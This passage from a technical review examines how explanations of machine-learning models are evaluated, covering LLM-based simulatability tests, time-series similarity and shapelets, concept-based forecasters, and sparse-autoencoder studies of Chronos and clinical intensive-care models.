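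On new texts, a language model judged how relevant the assigned concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94. The developers count anything from 2 upwards as a success, meaning that the concept is at least minimally present, which is a generous standard for labels that are supposed to give the concepts their meaning. (On smaller samples from the earlier stages, human ratings were about 0.4 higher than the language model's.)

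They also tested the concept names with people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw words that occur unusually often in texts labelled with that concept and tried to name what the words had in common. Annotators judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and found them borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names about as highly as names written by other people, and far higher than the names of related but different concepts.

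This is decent evidence that the automatic names are no worse than human ones. But the words came from the labelled texts, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so the study tested the names before the model had learned them and can't show whether the model's "football" direction responds to football.

The paper reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Across smaller models, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. These are the developer's own measurements.

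### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

All these methods need testing with readers, but testing many methods on many datasets would take a great many people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the people with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model receives a description of a classification task and an explanation of the classifier, usually with some texts and the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without explanations for those texts. The score is the share of correct predictions. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about seven dollars.

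They compared several ways of finding concepts, mostly showing each concept as the five words that activate it most. If a concept could also take negative values, they added the five words with the most negative values. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, a related method, tied for second. Two other ways of compressing latent representations, PCA and SVD, did worse than giving the simulator no explanation. The ranking was similar with two of Google's Gemini models as simulators. Non-negative matrix factorisation needs representations without negative numbers, so it could be used with only two of the five classifiers, and there is less evidence for its rank than for the others.

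A more serious problem was that explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator saw the real names of the classes. It seemed to classify the texts itself, without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon".

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined both conditions with newer simulators. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since perfect agreement on the other half contributes only 50 points. They had no information about this particular classifier, so the same texts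 were probably difficult for both the simulators and the classifier.

Neither explanations (concepts, word scores or written justifications) nor example texts with the classifier's answers meaningfully changed the simulator's scores. In one test, the simulator had to use biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. A sparse autoencoder provided a sensible concept for dentists ("D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth"), while SVD provided one about professors that counted against the dentist class. The average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance, presumably because the simulator's own classifications were less reliable there.

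Hiding the class names didn't solve the problem. The researchers made a deliberately empty explanation that uses the classes themselves as concepts, and it beat every real method. In effect, it shows the simulator that "Class_0" corresponds to "surgeon", which is like explaining a zebra classifier by "looks like a zebra". The gains in the 2025 experiments may therefore partly reflect how well the displayed words revealed the hidden names.

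People can take the same shortcut. The participants who matched photographs of kitchens to other kitchens didn't need to understand the classifier either. But this doesn't make a language model a good substitute for people, who may find different texts confusing and different explanations helpful. In 2025, Poché and colleagues conceded that there was no proof people would rank the methods in the same order as language models do. In 2026 they recommended testing more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators, and including an explanation that merely leaks the label. If a method doesn't score higher than that explanation, a high score isn't evidence that it explains the classifier.

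## How do they work for time series?

People can understand a film review or recognise what is in a picture before they see any explanation of the model's answer, but few can understand a heartbeat trace or two days of intensive-care measurements. A single reading means as little as a single pixel, and even when the readings are drawn as a curve, they often mean nothing to people without training. Showing these people a second curve that the model treats as similar may not help them.

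### When are two traces alike?

Ordinary distance fails even on simple traces. Take two recordings with the same spike at different times, A = (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0). They differ by 5 in two places, so the distance between them is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07. Each is only 5 away from a flat line of zeros. By this measure, A is closer to a trace with no spike than to one with the same spike two steps later. The same problem arose with the red ball that moved across the frame.

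Dynamic time warping removes it by stretching the traces before comparing them. Each reading in one trace may match one or several neighbouring readings in the other, as long as the order stays the same, and the method chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. The two zeros at the start of A can match the four at the start of B, the spikes match each other, and the zeros at the end match too, so the distance is 0.

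Warping can also remove differences that matter. It gives a distance of 0 between a brief spike, (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a long plateau, (0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0), because the single 5 in the first can match all four in the second. Duration can matter when comparing heartbeats, since a slow recovery after the main peak is one sign of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Analysts therefore usually limit how far the method may stretch a trace.

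Neither measure depends on the model, but comparing latent representations does. The network's design partly determines which differences between traces are lost in those representations. Suppose a network slides a small spike detector along the trace and keeps only its highest response. A and B then have the same latent representation, while the flat line has a different one. A network that predicts electricity demand would probably represent A and B differently, because spikes at noon and midnight have different consequences. If two traces are far apart in latent distance but close under warping, the model may be using the time of the spike.

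### Real traces, idealised traces and edited ones

People without medical training can still compare shapes if each example comes with a label. Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, tested whether real traces or artificial ones work better for this. They used heartbeats, which were either normal or ischaemic, and simulated readings from noisy machine sensors. Each participant saw four labelled traces per dataset, two for each class, and then classified 15 new signals from each. The traces came from one of three methods:

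- **Real examples:** the method groups the training traces by their latent representations in the classifier and shows the real trace nearest the centre of each group.
- **Separate prototypes:** a second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild the traces while preserving the classifier's outputs. The method shows the traces that this network builds from the centres of its own groups.
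- **Built-in prototypes:** the classifier learns its own prototypes and classifies each signal by its distance from them.

The participants were students and research staff who worked on safety-critical applications, not clinicians. After exclusions, the study had 2,190 answers from 73 people. Guessing would get about 50% of the answers right.

| What people saw | Heartbeats | Simulated sensors | Both |
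|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Separate prototypes | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Built-in prototypes | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

Obermair and colleagues emphasise that the confidence intervals for the totals don't overlap, but these intervals are too narrow for 2,190 answers. Their subgroup figures imply about 690 answers for real examples and 800 for separate prototypes, which would give margins of about 3.3 and 2.8 points instead of 2.4 and 2.2. The intervals would then overlap slightly. The gap of 5.5 points would still be about 2.5 standard errors if all the answers were independent, but each person gave 30 of them, so the advantage of the separate prototypes is likely but not certain.

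It may also have little to do with the classifier. The autoencoder filters out noise, which makes the shape of a typical ischaemic beat easier to see, so people could match shapes without learning how the classifier works. People who took a second survey did 6.8% better on heartbeats and 5.1% better on sensors, so they were learning the datasets. People also saw the same four traces whatever signal they were judging, so the study didn't test nearest neighbours, which people preferred for heartbeats in the survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues.

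In 2021, Delaney and colleagues proposed a method that finds the nearest training trace from a different class and copies its most important stretch into the trace being explained. The method lengthens this stretch until the prediction changes. For a beat that the model calls ischaemic, the result might be the same beat with the recovery of a normal one. This counterfactual shows which part of the trace has to differ for the prediction to change, which neighbours don't show. The copied stretch is realistic because it comes from a real recording, but the joins may not be. Someone who can't read heartbeats will see where the two curves differ but may not recognise the difference as a slow recovery.

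### Short patterns and rhythms

Shapelets are one way to give a curve parts that people can discuss. They are short patterns whose presence helps to identify a class. To test for a shapelet, one slides it along the trace and records its distance from the best-matching stretch. The shapelet (0, 5, 0) has a distance of 0 from both A and B and a distance of 5 from the flat line. One can turn this distance into a number between 0 and 1, so "this trace contains a spike" is a concept in the sense used so far. The concept also has a picture, the shapelet itself, which someone can name later.

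Like an image segment, a shapelet has to be one continuous piece, so it can't easily capture a slow trend across the whole recording or a rhythm that is only slightly too fast. A shapelet may also describe the data well without describing the model, because a search based only on how well patterns separate the classes will find the same ones whichever classifier is being explained.

Rhythms are easier to describe by frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues explain an existing model in these terms by putting two steps in front of it, one that converts the trace into frequencies and one that converts the frequencies back. The two steps cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but an attribution method can now score the frequencies that the first step produces.

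Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and the trace is (3, 1, 3, 1). The output is 4. Scoring each reading separately gives +3, −1, +3 and −1, so half of the readings appear to count against the result. The trace can also be written as the sum of a steady level, (2, 2, 2, 2), and an alternation, (1, −1, 1, −1). The steady level contributes 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0, and the alternation contributes all 4. The model's output therefore depends on the alternation and is unaffected by the steady level, which is hard to see from the scores for single readings.

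An engineer who diagnoses machines by their vibrations could check a score for 50 cycles per second against what she knows. To most other people, that score means no more than a score for a time step. Scores for frequencies also don't show when something happened, unless the method analyses short windows one after another. Scoring frequencies is still feature attribution, so the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can still apply.

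### The heartbeat experiment

Cardiologists have names for several kinds of abnormal heartbeat, so researchers can test a network for them directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a small network to tell normal beats from abnormal ones, using recordings of single heartbeats with 187 time steps each. They then tested it for four concepts: premature ventricular beats, supraventricular beats, fusion beats and "unknown". As with digits and birds, they compared each method's scores with the share of each class that shows a concept. The correlation was 0.99 for concept regions (TCAR) and 0.74 for TCAV.

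These concepts nearly restate the label. Every abnormal beat belongs to one of the four kinds and no normal beat does, so anyone who knows the concept already knows the class. Saying that a beat is abnormal because it is a fusion beat gives the kind of abnormality, but not the feature of the curve that the network responded to. "Unknown" isn't even a property that a cardiologist could look for. The high correlation does suggest that the network separates the four kinds in latent space, although its task didn't require that.

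The lower figure again doesn't show that TCAV failed. Suppose the four kinds make up 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of the abnormal beats and none of the normal ones. Making a beat more like any of them should raise the "abnormal" score and lower the "normal" one, so the correct TCAV score for every kind is 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class. These eight correct scores have a correlation of only 0.75 with the shares, about the same as the reported 0.74.

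Concepts in health records can also begin and end during a patient's stay. In 2021, Mincu and colleagues extended TCAV to networks that make repeated predictions from such records, and tested the extended method on synthetic data and intensive care records. It lets an analyst examine both whether and when a concept mattered.

### Forecasts that pass through concepts

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, but meaningful high-level concepts are often hard to define for time series. In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) note this difficulty and use two concepts that suit almost any series, the hour of the day and the output of a simple linear forecaster. They trained a separate part of a forecasting network's middle layer to resemble each concept and sometimes left a third part free. They also removed the connection that would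 have let information bypass the layer. Accuracy was mostly unaffected across six benchmarks.

The hour of the day is easy to understand and proved useful. When the timestamps in the data were shifted, the model could be corrected by editing that part of the layer instead of retraining. The linear forecaster is an odd concept because it is a second model rather than a property of the series, though a reader can inspect its weights. Training also rewards only resemblance to the concepts, so leakage is still possible.

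Temporal logic can define concepts more precisely. Van Sprang and colleagues report that Ferfoglia and colleagues (2024) used logical formulas as concepts for detecting faults in machines. For example, a formula might state that the temperature never stays above a threshold for longer than a set time. Such a formula has an exact meaning, and a computer can check whether any recording satisfies it.

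In *ConceptTS*, Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026) have a language model write rules of this kind as short programs. They built a model that forecasts air quality in Beijing using concepts such as "wind speed is rising" and "morning rush hour". The language model receives summaries of the training data and proposes concepts for the recent past, for short intervals of the forecast period and for that period as a whole. It also writes a Python test for each concept, and these tests label every training example. The researchers discard concepts that are too rare or too common, and train the forecaster to predict the rest before it makes its forecast.

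The concept "wind speed is rising" is defined by a rule that anyone can read and check, unlike the unlabelled "black wings" in an image bottleneck. The forecaster can still predict the concept wrongly, but its intended meaning is clear. The method works because wind speed already has a meaning. To use it on heartbeats, someone would first have to write a program that recognises a slow recovery.

Using only past data, the model had an average error within 5% of the best competitor's. When the researchers replaced its concept values with the opposite of the true labels, the error rose from 15.371 to 99.661, so the model clearly uses the concepts. However, reversing every label at once can describe weather that never occurs, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about any single concept. The model also has a side channel for details that yes-or-no concepts can't express, such as exact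 amounts, and an explanation that lists only the concepts omits those details.

### Looking inside a general forecasting model

Some newer forecasting models, called time-series foundation models, learn from many kinds of series and can then forecast ones they have never seen. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied sparse autoencoders at six points in one of these models, Chronos, and obtained 49,152 directions, which he calls features. He then fed the model artificial series with known properties, such as a trend, a seasonal cycle or a sudden jump, and named each feature after the property it correlated with best, if the correlation was strong enough. Only 17.2% of the features got a name. The share was highest, at 59.8%, in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the past values.

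Mishra then removed single features and measured the change in CRPS, an error score for forecasts that give a range of possible values. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, but most of the harm probably came from replacing the original latent vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which happens with every removal. Mishra takes the result as evidence that the model uses every feature he tested. If each feature carried information of its own, the increases in error should vary, and removing many features should do more damage than removing a few. But in the largest test, on the last encoder layer, removing 200 features one at a time raised the error by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. When he removed features together, the error was almost the same with the fewest removed (3.59) as with all 200 removed (3.58).

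The features in the middle of the encoder do seem to matter. The error rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as Mishra removed up to 64 of them, and a constant reconstruction error can't explain that rise. Only 25.8% of the features in that layer had names, so the forecasts didn't depend most on the part of the network that was easiest to name.

The most common feature name in the middle layer of Chronos was "upward jump", so Mishra concludes that the model relies on detecting abrupt changes. But he counted 1,024 features for upward jumps there and fewer than ten for downward ones, and a layer that specialised in abrupt changes should presumably detect both. Many of the "upward jump" features may respond to something else that the artificial upward jumps had in common, such as a high final level. Mishra didn't test the names with people.

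*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) proposes a better measure of a feature's effect. It compares the forecasts made from the autoencoder's reconstruction with and without the feature, so the autoencoder's own error is in both. This is one of six checks the paper recommends. Another is whether a feature tracks something measurable in the raw series, such as its slope or volatility. The paper treats the checks as separate because a feature may track the slope closely but have no effect on the forecast.

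Liu and Xie's own sparse autoencoder is designed for time series. It has some features that all variables share and others for each variable, and it discourages features from switching on and off between neighbouring stretches that look alike. On four datasets, it reconstructed latent vectors and preserved forecasts better than four other autoencoders. The forecast comparison is less fair, because only their autoencoder received extra training to preserve forecasts. It wasn't consistently best at matching physical properties. Liu and Xie say that good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, and none of the six checks involves a reader.

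*TimeSAE* (2026) turns the active concepts back into a trace, so the explanation takes the same form as the input. That suits a cardiologist, but anyone who couldn't read the original trace won't be able to read the explanation either.

### Concepts in front of clinicians

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did ask clinicians. They studied models that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, with more than 130 kinds of measurement, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Their autoencoder learns 1,280 concepts, each with weights for a few measurements and up to four soft-edged time windows. If a window is centred at hour 30 with a width of 4 hours, a reading at hour 30 counts fully, one at hour 34 counts 61% and one at hour 42 about 1%. A language model then names each concept based on the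 patients in whom it is strongest. The names include kinds of shock and respiratory failure.

To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced the readings rated most important with the same patient's nearest reading of the same measurement and recorded how much the prediction changed. For four of the five models, replacing the readings their method picked changed the prediction more than replacing those picked by any competing method. On the fifth, their method did much worse than the best competitor, apparently because that model mixes the measurements together too early. Using a nearby reading is more realistic than using zero, but it has the same drawback as filling an image segment with its average colour. If a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low for two days, replacing one reading with the next barely changes the prediction, even if the model relies heavily on low blood pressure.

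The researchers also built in some of the readability by rewarding, during training, concepts whose measurements belong to a single organ system. Without the windows and this grouping, a measure of how well concepts keep to one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, while faithfulness hardly changed. Single-system concepts are easier to name, but a model might well combine signs from several systems, as doctors do when they diagnose sepsis.

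Four clinicians rated 30 of the names, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. They also compared two explanations for each of 50 patients, both written by a language model, one from the named concepts and the other from Integrated Gradients scores for single readings. By majority vote, the clinicians more often preferred the concept version for its reasoning and its usefulness in practice, while the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. A language model acting as judge gave similar results. For reasoning, it picked the concept version in 33 cases and the other in 15, with 2 ties.

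Most of this advantage seems to come from the names. When Yeo and colleagues removed them and left only the measurements and times, the concepts no longer clearly beat the scores for single readings. This is partly to be expected, since concepts are meant to give readers familiar terms. But a language model chose the names, and Yeo and colleagues warn that language models can write a fluent medical explanation from almost any input. They didn't show clinicians similar patients, so we can't tell from this study whether those would have helped more. They also didn't ask the clinicians to predict the model's output, so the clinicians' votes, like other preferences, are weak evidence of how the model reached its predictions.
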